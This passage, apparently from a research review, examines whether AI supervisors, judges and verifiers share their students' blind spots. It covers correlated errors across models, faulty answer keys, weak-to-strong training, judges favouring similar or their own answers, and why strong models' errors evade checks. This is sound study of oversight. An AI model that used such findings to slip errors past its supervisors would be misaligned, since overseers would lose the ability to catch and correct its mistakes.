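These figures complicate P3, the premise that a supervisor is useful only if it is capable. Suppose one frontier judge checks another's verdicts by comparing them with its own. If each is wrong on 11% of pairs and their errors have a correlation of 0.42, the checker would miss 48% of the other's errors because it would make them too. An open-weight checker might be wrong on 25% of pairs, a figure chosen for illustration, and have an error correlation of 0.07 with the frontier judge. It would miss only 34% of the frontier judge's errors despite being much less accurate. But it would also object to 24% of the frontier judge's right verdicts, compared with 6% for the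 frontier checker. The less capable supervisor would therefore be more useful only to a developer able to investigate many false alarms.

A test on harder questions was too small to support firm conclusions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 questions from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. All four models failed the same six questions. GPT-4.1 and the Claude models sometimes gave the same wrong answer with high confidence, but one of the comparisons included only 12 joint errors and was not statistically significant.

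#### Colombian law

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions without web search. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

The researchers also let the 15 models vote. The majority was right on 84.3% of questions, which was better than the average model (75%) but worse than the best one, Gemini 3.1 Pro (90.5%). If the models' errors had been unrelated, a vote among 15 models averaging 75% would have been right about 98% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but often only a minority were.

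This shortfall shows that errors coincide, but not that capability is the cause. The researchers found that models of similar capability gave similar answers, regardless of provider. For example, Claude Opus 4.5's answers were closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro's than to Claude Sonnet 4.5's. However, the researchers compared raw answers without adjusting for accuracy. Even if errors were unrelated, Opus and Gemini would both be right on 79% of questions, while the two weakest models would both be right on only 34%.

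#### Trading

In their market experiment with seven models and 64 scenarios, Ross and colleagues also took the part of each model's trades that mispricing did not explain and correlated it between the models in each of the 21 pairs. They then tested the pair's average capability and whether the two models shared a provider together as predictors of this correlation.

Ross and colleagues found that capability significantly predicted how correlated two models' errors were, whether they measured it by MMLU-Pro scores or by ratings from users who compared chatbots' replies. Capability and shared provider together accounted for 58% of the variation between pairs with the MMLU-Pro scores and 48% with the user ratings, but sharing a provider made no significant difference. The researchers infer that buying models from several companies would not remove the main source of correlation.

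The data don't support that strong an inference. The paper lists two models from each of four companies, so at most four of the 21 pairs can share a provider, and a real effect could easily go undetected. The trades also have no answer key, so a correlated trade need not be a mistake. Weak models may also respond more erratically, which would lower their correlation with every other model even if capable models had no errors in common.

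#### Forecasting

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes are now known. The models' errors had pairwise correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Some questions had resolved before the models were trained, so the models might have known the outcomes. Spiro therefore repeated the analysis without the 154 questions that all three had answered correctly with extreme confidence. The average correlation rose only slightly, from 0.77 to 0.78.

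Spiro concludes that the three models amount to a single oracle with some noise, but the measure can't support this. It defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Subtracting the same outcome from two forecasts makes the errors move together even if the forecasts have nothing in common. Suppose that half of the questions resolve as yes, and two forecasters who know nothing pick their probabilities independently, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and each set of forecasts has a variance of 0.04, so the correlation between the errors is:

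0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86

This is higher than any of the correlations Spiro reports. Calculating the correlation separately for questions that resolved yes and questions that resolved no would solve the problem, because the outcome would then be constant within each group. The correlation between résumé ratings has a similar flaw, because Kim and colleagues subtract the same human rating from both models' ratings.

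All three models in Spiro's data overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared fault. But three models are too few to show whether the error grows or shrinks with capability.

### Other causes of the same pattern

The leaderboard studies provide the best evidence that more capable models make more similar errors. P1 and P2 would explain this, but so would several other causes.

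One possible explanation for shared mistakes is shared training text. Comparing models only across developers removes the effect of data that only one company uses, but all the major developers train on much of the public internet. A more capable model may learn that text more thoroughly, including its false claims. Spiro offers this as one explanation for the correlated forecasts, along with similar post-training and similar architectures, but doesn't separate the three. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) grouped 37 models by their wrong answers on MMLU-Pro and found that DeepSeek-Coder-V2 was unusual, perhaps because its developer had tuned it on computer code. This fits the training-text explanation, but it is a single case.

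Shared text and convergence are compatible explanations, since Huh and colleagues also expect models to reflect the statistics of their data. But if shared text causes the shared mistakes, a supervisor trained on other text should make different ones, even if it is just as capable as the student. If every capable model converges on the same representation regardless of its data, training the supervisor on other text won't help.

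Another possible cause is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. A distilled model can inherit both the abilities and the errors of the original. If many developers distill from the same few strong models, accuracy and similarity will rise together even if independently trained models don't converge. Leaving out pairs from the same developer doesn't rule this out, because a company can train on a competitor's outputs. Kim and colleagues found two HELM models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, that gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. One such pair has little effect on an average over thousands of pairs, but it shows that public information about how models are related may be incomplete.

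Similar post-training probably also contributes. That would explain why the trend is steeper among instruction-tuned models, and why instruction tuning brought the Falcon3 transformer so much closer to its competitors. But post-training can't explain the whole trend if similarity also rises among base models, as Goel and colleagues' comparison of the two slopes implies.

#### Attractive wrong options

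The trend could also arise if better models are more likely to choose the same tempting wrong option. Suppose a question has one right option and nine wrong ones. Two weak models that guess among all nine wrong options will choose the same one 11% of the time. Two stronger models may know enough to rule out seven of the nine without knowing the answer. If they guess between the remaining two, they will agree half of the time because they have the same partial knowledge, even though they share no false belief. Kim and colleagues note that some wrong answers may be closer to the right one and that more accurate models may prefer them.

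Bradley found that a model can favor one answer option even without seeing the question. He repeatedly gave GPT-4o nine reading-comprehension problems without their passages. On three of them, it chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, even though he shuffled the options. When he removed the questions too and left only the answer options, the model still chose some options far more often than others, though not always the same ones as before. The wording of an option may therefore explain some shared errors that have nothing to do with the subject of the question.

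A study needs a better baseline than random picks to account for wrong options that attract many models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) estimates how often two models' wrong answers should match on a GPQA question from how often the other models' wrong answers match on it. If nearly every model that misses a question picks option C, two more models that pick C are no more alike than expected. The leaderboard studies don't make this adjustment, so their results combine the effect of attractive options with any similarity specific to a pair of models.

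Models can also make the same mistakes because they prefer certain answer letters. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) tested whether questions fall into groups that a model tends to get right or wrong together, as they should if some models lack knowledge that others have. Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali moved the options to different letters, the pattern followed the letter, not the question. It also depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. When he counted an answer as correct only if the model got it right in every arrangement, only a marginal pattern remained, which he traced to two pairs of near-duplicate models and the same small model.

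This is evidence against the idea that models fall into groups with distinctive gaps in knowledge, but it doesn't rule out errors that almost every model makes. Ali's method detects questions on which models differ in the same way, so a question that all 24 models fail would count only as hard. But a supervisor would miss a student's error on that kind of question.

### Wrong answer keys

Some recorded joint errors are correct answers marked wrong because the answer key is wrong. Two models that both give the right answer to such a question will appear to have made the same mistake. This happens more often as models improve, because better models are more likely to give the right answer.

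Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 two-option questions and the answer key is wrong for 300 of them, or 3%. Two models each have a true error rate of 30%, and their true errors are unrelated. Both models are wrong on 9% of the 9,700 questions with a correct key, or 873. On the other 300, both are marked wrong when both are right, which happens 49% of the time, or on 147 questions. The record therefore contains 1,020 joint errors, and 14% of them come from wrong keys.

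| True error rate of each model | Joint errors in the record | Joint errors due to bad keys | Share due to bad keys | Error consistency in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1,020 | 147 | 14% | 0.02 |
| 15% | 435 | 217 | 50% | 0.10 |
| 5% | 295 | 271 | 92% | 0.33 |

At a true error rate of 5%, both models are wrong on only 24 correctly keyed questions, so 92% of the recorded joint errors come from bad keys. Error consistency rises from 0.02 to 0.33 as the models improve, even though their true errors remain unrelated. A researcher who trusted the key would conclude that capable models make the same mistakes.

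Bradley found cases of this. Among the MMLU-Pro questions that all or nearly all of his 37 models failed, he picked out seven on which at least 36 models gave the same answer, which was marked wrong. Six of the seven had either a wrong key or more than one right option. He regards such questions as exceptional and thinks most keys are correct. This is plausible, since all 37 models failed 160 questions and gave different answers on most of them. But near-unanimous answers look most like a shared blind spot, and here they came mostly from faulty questions.

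Expert reviewers can also miss faulty questions. Manrique and colleagues examined the ten questions that were hardest for their 15 models. At most one model answered each correctly. One question had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Two others referred to a document that the models had not received, and the researchers classified another as ambiguous. When several models fail such questions, it is weak evidence that they share false beliefs.

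The trend studies do not appear to have corrected for wrong answer keys. Goel and colleagues kept only MMLU-Pro questions whose text and key were the same in every model's record, but this does not remove keys that are wrong in every record. Kim and colleagues compared answers with the published keys. Both studies include MMLU-Pro, so they may have used some of the same wrong keys.

Bad keys are unlikely to explain most of what these studies found, because many of the models made plenty of real errors. Even Llama 3.1 70B got only 51% right on the subset of MMLU-Pro that Goel and colleagues used to study judges. Suppose that two models are each truly wrong on half of a set of ten-option questions, and pick at random among the wrong options. If 3% of the keys are wrong, the models will give the same "wrong" answer in 13% of joint errors, compared with 11% if every key is right. Kim and colleagues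 measured 42%. But if the models' true error rate were 5%, the same bad keys would raise the figure from 11% to 85%. Researchers who repeat these studies with today's best models will therefore have to check the keys first, or use benchmarks on which the models still make many real errors.

Wrong labels could distort the result for frontier judges more, because their recorded error rate is only 11%. If their true errors were unrelated, wrong labels on just under 6% of the RewardBench pairs would be enough to produce the correlation of 0.42. But the same labels would also cause correct answers from open-weight judges to be counted as errors. An open-weight judge with a true error rate of 25% would then have a correlation of about 0.17 with the frontier judges, more than twice the 0.07 that the study found. Wrong labels therefore probably don't explain all of the correlation between frontier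 judges, unless the open-weight judges' true error rate is much higher than 25%.

### From similar errors to similar representations

Together, the leaderboard studies make it likely that more capable models' recorded errors coincide more than their accuracies alone would predict. They don't show that similar representations are the cause, because they compare only answers. Goel and colleagues cite an earlier argument that models with similar internal mechanisms make similar mistakes, so comparing mistakes can substitute for examining the mechanisms. That argument assumes something close to P2, so a study that relies on it can't also test P2.

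Greater capability could increase both kinds of similarity without one causing the other. As models improve, they may group inputs in similar ways because they have learned the same broad categories, and may give the same wrong answers because they no longer guess at random.

A better test would compare pairs of models that are equally accurate and have had similar post-training, on equally difficult questions with verified answer keys. If the pairs with more similar representations also shared more errors, that would directly support P2. To establish causation, researchers would need to change how similar two models are without making either less capable, which Goel and colleagues describe as an open problem.

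A developer choosing a supervisor can measure error overlap without knowing its cause, but how to reduce the overlap depends on the cause. If the models make the same errors because they trained on the same text, a supervisor trained on different text would help. If the errors were copied through distillation, it would help to use a supervisor that was never distilled from the student's model family. If the shared errors come mainly from wrong answers in the test's answer key, the developer should correct the test before replacing the supervisor.

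## Experiments that pair supervisors with students

Leaderboard records show where two models both make mistakes, but neither model supervises the other. In other experiments, one model trains or judges another, and researchers test whether similarity between the two makes the supervision worse.

### Similarity and what a student gains

Goel and colleagues tested training with the weak-to-strong set-up. They used four supervisors with 1 to 3 billion parameters, three students with 7 to 9 billion, and 15 language tasks, which gave 12 pairs of models and 180 training runs. In each run, they measured the CAPA between the fine-tuned supervisor and the student before training the student on the supervisor's labels. The gain is how much the student's accuracy on a separate test set rose from its starting level.

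The more similar the two models were at the start, the less the student gained, with a correlation of −0.85. Differences in accuracy explain much of this. A student that does little better than guessing on a task makes errors largely unrelated to any other model's, so its CAPA with the supervisor is low. It can also gain a lot from almost any competent supervisor. When Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap between supervisor and student, the correlation shrank to −0.35. This was still statistically significant, but it accounts for only about 12% of the variation in gains that the accuracy gap leaves unexplained.

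Goel and colleagues attribute the remaining link to complementary knowledge, meaning what the supervisor gets right and the student gets wrong. Two equally accurate models have more complementary knowledge when their errors overlap less. Burns and colleagues had instead attributed the gains to elicitation, in which the supervisor's labels draw out what the student already knows. To compare the explanations, Goel and colleagues also fine-tuned each student on correct answers to estimate the most that elicitation could achieve.

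| | Average accuracy | Points above the student's start |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% | 0 |
| Supervisor | 79.2% | 4.1 |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% | 7.4 |
| Student trained on correct answers | 86.3% | 11.2 |
| Items that the supervisor or the student trained on correct answers gets right | 89.2% | 14.1 |

The last row is a higher ceiling than the one Burns and colleagues used because it includes what only the supervisor knows. The averages also imply that on about 10% of test items, the supervisor was wrong and the student trained on correct answers was right, so only the student's own knowledge could help. Students trained on the supervisor's labels got 71.9% of these items right. They got 42.2% right on the roughly 3% of items where only the supervisor was right. Elicitation could therefore account for about 7 points of these students' final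 accuracy, and complementary knowledge for about 1.

Even the 1 point may be too high. Two training runs of the same model rarely produce exactly the same mistakes, so a student could get some of these items right by chance. A second student trained on correct answers would show how often that happens. Goel and colleagues also found that on unseen items, students often gave the answers they would have given before training, so they missed much of the supervisor's complementary knowledge.

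Based on the same averages, the supervisor was wrong on an estimated 79% of the items missed by the student trained on correct answers, which corresponds to an error consistency of about 0.55. Both models had learned from correct answers to the same tasks, and any errors in the answer keys would add to the overlap. But the models were small, so heavy overlap doesn't require great capability.

The experiment supports only limited conclusions. The "weak" supervisors started out 4.1 points more accurate than the students, so part of the gain is ordinary learning from a more accurate model. Burns and colleagues were concerned with the opposite situation, in which the student is more capable than its supervisor from the start. Goel and colleagues also measured similarity but did not vary it, so the tasks on which two models differ may simply be those that fine-tuning improves most.

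CAPA compares answers, so the result doesn't show whether similar representations would reduce the gain. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) gives a reason to expect that they would, because in its theoretical model the similarity of the two representations is a key influence on the gain. It also suggests that a difference in capability can make representations differ. A weak and a strong model may have similar representations of cows and camels, but only the strong one may have learned each animal's typical habitat. Two equally strong models would lack this source of difference.

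### Judges that favor similar models

Goel and colleagues also had nine judges mark 39 models' written answers to 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions that made sense without answer options. The judges had no answer key. Each model answered the same questions in multiple-choice form, and the researchers used those answers to measure its true accuracy and its CAPA with each judge.

Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. For example, Qwen2.5-72B approved 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, but 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model was more accurate in the multiple-choice version, at 51% compared with 41%.

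Accuracy again explains part of the correlation, because more accurate models deserve higher scores and are more similar to capable judges. The bias remained in every judge after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.65 for the five judges with fewer than 32 billion parameters and 0.35 to 0.45 for the four larger ones. A score counts all approvals, so a judge could favor a similar model by rejecting fewer of its right answers or by accepting more of its wrong ones, and only the second would be a shared blind spot.

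In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the judge's own multiple-choice answers served as the key. The judges were the most accurate models from different companies or architectures. They overrated models less accurate than themselves, in some cases most of all those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. A short calculation shows why. Let *s* be the judge's error rate, *b* the share of questions that judge and student both get wrong, and *m* the share of those questions on which their wrong answers match. The judge wrongly credits a share *mb* of the student's answers and wrongly rejects a share *s* − *b*, so:

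overrating = *mb* − (*s* − *b*) = (1 + *m*)*b* − *s*

On HELM, *m* averaged 60%. At that value, a judge overrates a student only if the student also gets wrong more than 62.5% of the questions that the judge gets wrong. Suppose the judge is wrong on 20% of questions and a weak student on 40%, with both wrong on 16% of all questions. The judge then overrates the student by 5.6 percentage points. If a strong student is wrong on 10% of questions, and the judge is wrong on all of those too, the judge underrates it by 4 points. Any student whose error rate is less than 62.5% of the judge's will receive too low a score, however much their errors overlap.

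If a developer trained its strongest model on such a judge's verdicts, the training would push the model toward the judge's mistakes.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) tested how models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images, including answers they had produced themselves. The researchers hid which model had produced each answer and adjusted for how lenient each judge was, how convincing each model's errors were, and differences between questions. Every judge was still more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced that answer itself. This is direct evidence that a copy of the student makes a poor judge, although part of the effect could come from a general preference for its own answers, right or wrong.

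### Supervisors from other model families

A developer could avoid using a copy by choosing a model from another family. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared these choices across 37 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and nine benchmarks. In their set-up, a student keeps producing answers to a question until its supervisor approves one. If it can try as often as necessary, its final accuracy approaches the share of the supervisor's approvals that are right, which is called the supervisor's precision:

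gain from checking = supervisor's precision − student's accuracy

Suppose a student is right 60% of the time, and the supervisor approves 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the supervisor approves 54 right ones and 12 wrong ones, so its precision is 82%, a gain of 22 points over the student's accuracy. If the supervisor shared more of the student's blind spots and approved 60% of the wrong answers, the gain would be only 9 points.

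The gain was smallest when a model checked itself, larger when it checked other models from its family, and generally largest when it checked models from another family. In these tests, models that were better at solving the problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and from others in their family, but slightly fewer from models in other families. This only partly fits the argument about shared blind spots, which predicts that capable supervisors will miss more of a capable student's errors whatever family the student comes from.

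Lu and colleagues converted each written solution into a vector and measured how close two models' solutions were on average. Even in 108 pairs from different families, supervisors accepted more wrong answers from students whose solutions resembled their own, and the gain was smaller. High accuracy could also explain this correlation. Two models that are usually right will write similar solutions, and accurate students leave less room for improvement and tend to make errors that are harder to detect.

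*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of model family because it compares supervisors of similar size. The researchers trained probes to detect wrong answers from Qwen2.5-7B. A standard probe reads only the activations of the model that answered, but these probes also used information from a second model. When two second models were the same size, the one from a different family helped more. Within a family, the larger model helped more, but adding even a 3-billion-parameter model improved on the standard probe. A weaker model's activations can therefore contain information about a student's errors that a probe doesn't find in the student's own. This gives some support to the objection that residual features could help a supervisor, although a trained probe used the information here, and the second model may not have used it in its own verdicts.

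Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, found less benefit from using a reviewer from another developer. The test used 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. Models from OpenAI and Google looked for the errors, as did Opus. Song scored them by F1, which combines the share of planted errors a reviewer finds with the share of its reports that are correct. A single review by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 didn't score significantly better or worse than one by Opus in a fresh session, and a smaller Google model scored no higher than Opus.

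The reviewers found partly different errors. When the same model did both reviews, both reviews found 52% of the errors that at least one of them found, compared with 37% to 46% when the models differed. One Claude review and one from another developer's model together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two Claude reviews found 42.7%. But the mixed pair didn't find significantly more than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so its advantage over two Claude reviews may come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one. The study is small and has a single author, and its records of the Claude reviews don't include the model's original output.

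### Several supervisors instead of one

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether a varied panel solves the problem. Nine judges from seven model families each labeled 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A label counted as an error if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. If *N* judges have an average correlation of *ρ*, the variance formula that Ross and colleagues used gives their equivalent number of independent judges:

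*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Majority votes were right on 72.0% of pairs, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. Kohli calculated that nine judges with the same error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94%. On two other sets of sentences, the panel did worse than its best member, by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Standard ways of giving better judges more weight closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that expected from judges with independent errors, even with access to the correct labels.

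A panel still has some value to a developer who doesn't know which judge is best, because the average judge was right on only 67.5% of pairs. But even when all nine judges agreed, which they did on 319 pairs, they were wrong on 29. If a student made the same 29 mistakes, the whole panel would approve them. Some of these mistakes may be matters of interpretation, though. Kohli included many pairs on which people disagreed, and on the pairs that every judge got wrong, about half of the errors came from seeing a contradiction where most people didn't. The judges may share a stricter idea of contradiction rather than a gap in knowledge.

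Several supervisors can also write training labels together. In *EnsemW2S* (2025), a student trained on the combined labels of several weak models scored 2 to 3.2 points higher on three sets of multiple-choice questions than one trained by a single weak model. On harder questions from the same sets, the advantage was 1.2 to 2.4 points. The combined supervisors were about as accurate as the student they trained, so better labels could explain these gains just as well as diversity could. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues used a method that learns during training how much the student should rely on each weak supervisor. It gave more weight to the more accurate supervisors and matched or surpassed existing methods on inputs like those in training.

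Giving more accurate supervisors more weight is a sensible default, but it isn't always right. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) analyzes students whose answers are a linear function of their training labels. In one example, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. As in the two-essay example, the difference depends on whether the student can represent the supervisors' largest errors. In a simulation with structured errors, the correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was only 0.34.

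Li and Cai also prove that a developer cannot always find the best mix of supervisors by studying where they disagree. They construct two worlds in which the supervisors give exactly the same labels and train the same students, but the truth differs. The best mix gives the first supervisor five-eighths of the weight in one world and three-eighths in the other. The developer needs correct answers to find out which world is real. With more supervisors, the developer generally needs more correct answers, because there are more weights to estimate. The experiments use only simulated data, and the proofs don't cover full fine-tuning of a language model.

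### How capable a supervisor has to be

P3 holds that a supervisor is useful only if it is capable. The set-up of Lu and colleagues gives an exact test of this when the supervisor approves or rejects answers. If *a* is the student's accuracy, *R* the share of its right answers that the supervisor approves, and *W* the share of its wrong answers that it approves, then:

precision = *aR* / (*aR* + (1 − *a*)*W*)

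This is greater than *a* whenever *R* is greater than *W*. A supervisor therefore improves the student's results if it approves right answers even slightly more often than wrong ones, however poorly it would answer the questions itself. Burns and colleagues showed that a weak supervisor can also be useful for writing labels. P3 is false, then, if "capable" means as capable as the student. A weaker version may still be true, that a supervisor becomes less useful as the student becomes more capable relative to it.

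*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured this decline. Fifteen models solved problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judged one another's solutions. Better solvers were generally better judges, and on problems of medium difficulty the correlation between the two abilities was above 0.9. On hard problems, greater solving ability helped little. The judges' accuracy leveled off at about 65% in mathematics, where guessing gives 50%, and hardly improved in the other subjects.

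The student's ability also had a large effect. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The two Qwen models come from the same developer, but nearly all judges showed the same pattern. Zhou and colleagues compared only problems that every student sometimes got wrong, so the pattern didn't arise because the stronger student failed only the hardest problems.

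They attribute the pattern to the kinds of errors students make. Weak students contradict themselves or make obvious slips, while strong students tend to build consistently on an early mistake, which produces a convincing but wrong solution. By this explanation, a supervisor can miss an error because it is hard to spot, even if the supervisor doesn't share the student's false belief and the two models have quite different representations.

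At a detection rate of 17%, supervision helps only slightly. If a student is right 80% of the time and its supervisor approves 98% of right answers and 83% of wrong ones, only 82.5% of the approved answers are right. Using a stronger supervisor may not improve this. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o had little advantage over Qwen2.5-7B when the student was strong, because neither caught many of the student's errors.

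*Hard2Verify* (2025) found a similar pattern among stronger models that checked solutions to difficult, open-ended mathematics problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all detected errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, more easily than errors by the other two. Claude Sonnet 4 could not identify the stronger models' errors. GPT-5 caught a smaller share of Gemini's errors than of its own, so how hard a model's errors are to detect can matter more than whether the judge comes from the same company.

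Stronger supervisors usually help more in training, but only up to a point. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) tested a method for improving how well a model follows human preferences. A student with 7 billion parameters improved more with a supervisor of its own size than with one of 1.5 billion parameters. A model also improved more when it supervised itself than when a weaker model supervised it. A model can't give itself complementary knowledge, so such knowledge can't be the only source of improvement.

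*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) examines students that learn to reproduce a supervisor's output probabilities. Improving the supervisor helped up to a point, but beyond it the student did worse because it was less able to imitate the supervisor. This happens when the supervisor is too advanced for the student, whereas developers have the opposite problem with their strongest models. Together, these experiments do not identify a minimum capability below which a supervisor is useless, but they give developers a reason to prefer capable supervisors for capable students.

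### Checking an answer instead of producing one

If checking an answer takes less skill than producing one, a supervisor may catch a mistake it would have made itself, contrary to what the argument about shared blind spots assumes. Solving a Sudoku, for example, can take a long search, but anyone who can compare numbers can check that no row, column or box contains a repeat. A supervisor that would have failed to solve the puzzle can therefore still reject a wrong solution.

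Lu and colleagues found that checking brought larger gains on Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics problems than on questions about science, social science and everyday knowledge. Judging a factual answer takes about the same knowledge as giving it. A supervisor that would also have called Mercury the hottest planet can't find that error by rereading the student's answer. Some calculations are also hard to check. To verify the product of two matrices, for example, a supervisor may have to repeat most of the multiplication.

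A supervisor also has to use the easier method when one exists. Zhou and colleagues found that judges often solve the problem themselves and compare the results. On hard problems, this led them to reject correct answers, and in 39.1% of these rejections the judge had made a mistake in its own solution. A judge that works this way uses its own answer as the answer key, as Kim and colleagues' judges were designed to do, and loses the advantage of checking. Zhou and colleagues also cite earlier work in which judges' performance depended significantly on whether they could answer the question themselves.

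Another limit is that many students now check their own work. Lu and colleagues searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek models, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Such phrases don't prove that a model really checked its work, but self-checking may explain why Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gained almost nothing from checking their answers a second time. The errors left in a finished answer are the ones the student's own check missed, and a supervisor that checks the same way will probably miss them too.

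Training for step-by-step reasoning strengthened this effect. Lu and colleagues compared Qwen models before and after such training. The trained models solved more problems, but they also accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from checking themselves. The gain from checking models from other families, however, rose.

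## Comparisons of models trained on other inputs or for other goals

A supervisor from another company has usually been trained on much the same text as its student, and for much the same purpose. A developer who wants a supervisor with different blind spots could choose one that takes other kinds of input or was trained by another method, or could return to human reviewers. Any of these choices may make the supervisor less accurate, and under P3 a supervisor is useful only if it is capable.

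### Inputs that the student lacks

Huh and colleagues tested how much the information in a caption affects alignment between language and vision models. They took photographs with detailed descriptions and had a language model shorten each description to several lengths. They then compared language models' representations of the captions with vision models' representations of the photographs. The longer the captions, the better the representations aligned on average.

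A supervisor may keep knowledge that differs from its student's if it has information the student lacks. Suppose a photograph shows a man on a ladder that leans against a power line, but its caption reads only "a man on a ladder outside a house". A student that sees only the caption may call the scene safe. A supervisor that sees the photograph can reject this answer, however similar the models are otherwise.

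The test is limited evidence about supervisors because it measured representations rather than errors. It also varied the models' input rather than their training, so it doesn't show that training on images gives a model lasting knowledge that training on text does not. Caption length may also have affected the results, because Huh and colleagues averaged each language model's activations over the whole caption, and a longer caption gives a steadier average. Padding short captions with irrelevant words would help separate the effect of length from that of content.

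In the ladder example, the supervisor loses its advantage if the student can see the photograph too. The supervisor might still have learned something different from its training, but indirect evidence suggests that training on images and text together makes models more alike. CLIP's closer alignment with language models is one sign of this. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2024) compared 64 vision models and found that those trained on images and text together had the most similar representations, whatever their architecture or data. But Huh and colleagues note that CLIP's objective rewards only the information that pictures and captions share. A multimodal chatbot learns differently and may keep more of the information found only in images. Neither study tested whether a vision model catches a multimodal student's errors.

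This route also makes most supervision much less accurate, since a model trained only on images can't judge an essay or a computer program. Supervision may lose less accuracy if a capable language model is instead given information that the student didn't have, such as the relevant statute or the result of running the student's code. Manrique and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from their test on Colombian law, arguing that greater reliability has to come from better individual models or from grounding, which ties answers to outside sources, rather than from consensus among models.

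### Training methods and data

Image classifiers offer the clearest evidence on training methods because researchers have trained them in many ways to similar accuracy. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) compared 82 models with ResNet-50, a standard model trained on the labels of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. The main analysis included only models that classified 74% to 78% of ImageNet's test images correctly, so that differences in accuracy would not affect the result.

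The table gives some of these models. The last column follows from the other figures if ResNet-50's own accuracy is 76.5%.

| Second model | What differs from ResNet-50 | Accuracy | Images that only one of the two gets right | Share of ResNet-50's errors that the second model also gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another ResNet-50 | Random starting weights | 76.2% | 8.5% | 83% |
| SimCLR | Objective | 75.6% | 12.8% | 75% |
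| ViT-B/16 | Architecture | 74.6% | 14.7% | 73% |
| CLIP-S | Objective and data | 75.7% | 16.9% | 66% |
| CLIP-L, zero-shot | Objective and data, no ImageNet labels | 76.6% | 21.4% | 54% |
| ALIGN, zero-shot | Objective and data, no ImageNet labels | 75.5% | 23.0% | 53% |

CLIP and ALIGN learned to match images with captions from the web. Used zero-shot, they pick the category whose name best fits an image, without having trained on ImageNet's labels. With a ResNet-50 as the student, ALIGN would correctly classify 47% of the images the student got wrong, compared with 17% for a second ResNet-50. ALIGN was nearly as accurate overall as ResNet-50.

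Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also combined the models' predictions. ResNet-50 and ALIGN together were right on 83.4% of images, compared with 77.3% for two ResNet-50s. When only one of two very differently trained models was right, it tended to be the more confident one, so the combined prediction often matched its answer. CLIP-S was better at recognizing man-made things, and ResNet-50 was better at animals and other natural things. The study measured errors, not oversight, but a supervisor that disagrees with a student also has to know when to trust its own answer.

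Changing only the training objective seems to make little difference to a model's errors. SimCLR learned from the same photographs as ResNet-50 but without their labels, and its errors were more like ResNet-50's than those of a model with a different architecture were. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, likewise found that such self-supervised models made largely the same errors as models trained on labels. SimCLR coped better with some distortions, but so did models trained on labels when the researchers altered their training images in the same way as SimCLR's. Most of the extra difference in CLIP and ALIGN therefore probably comes from their data, or from combining new data with a new objective.

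Later training on the same labels can reduce this difference. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also tested CLIP-L and ALIGN after fitting a linear classifier to ImageNet's labels, which raised their accuracy to about 85% without changing their representations. From the published figures, error consistency with ResNet-50 rose from about 0.40 to 0.48 for CLIP-L and from about 0.37 to 0.47 for ALIGN. One possible reason is that the classifiers learned ImageNet's labeling conventions, including its mistakes.

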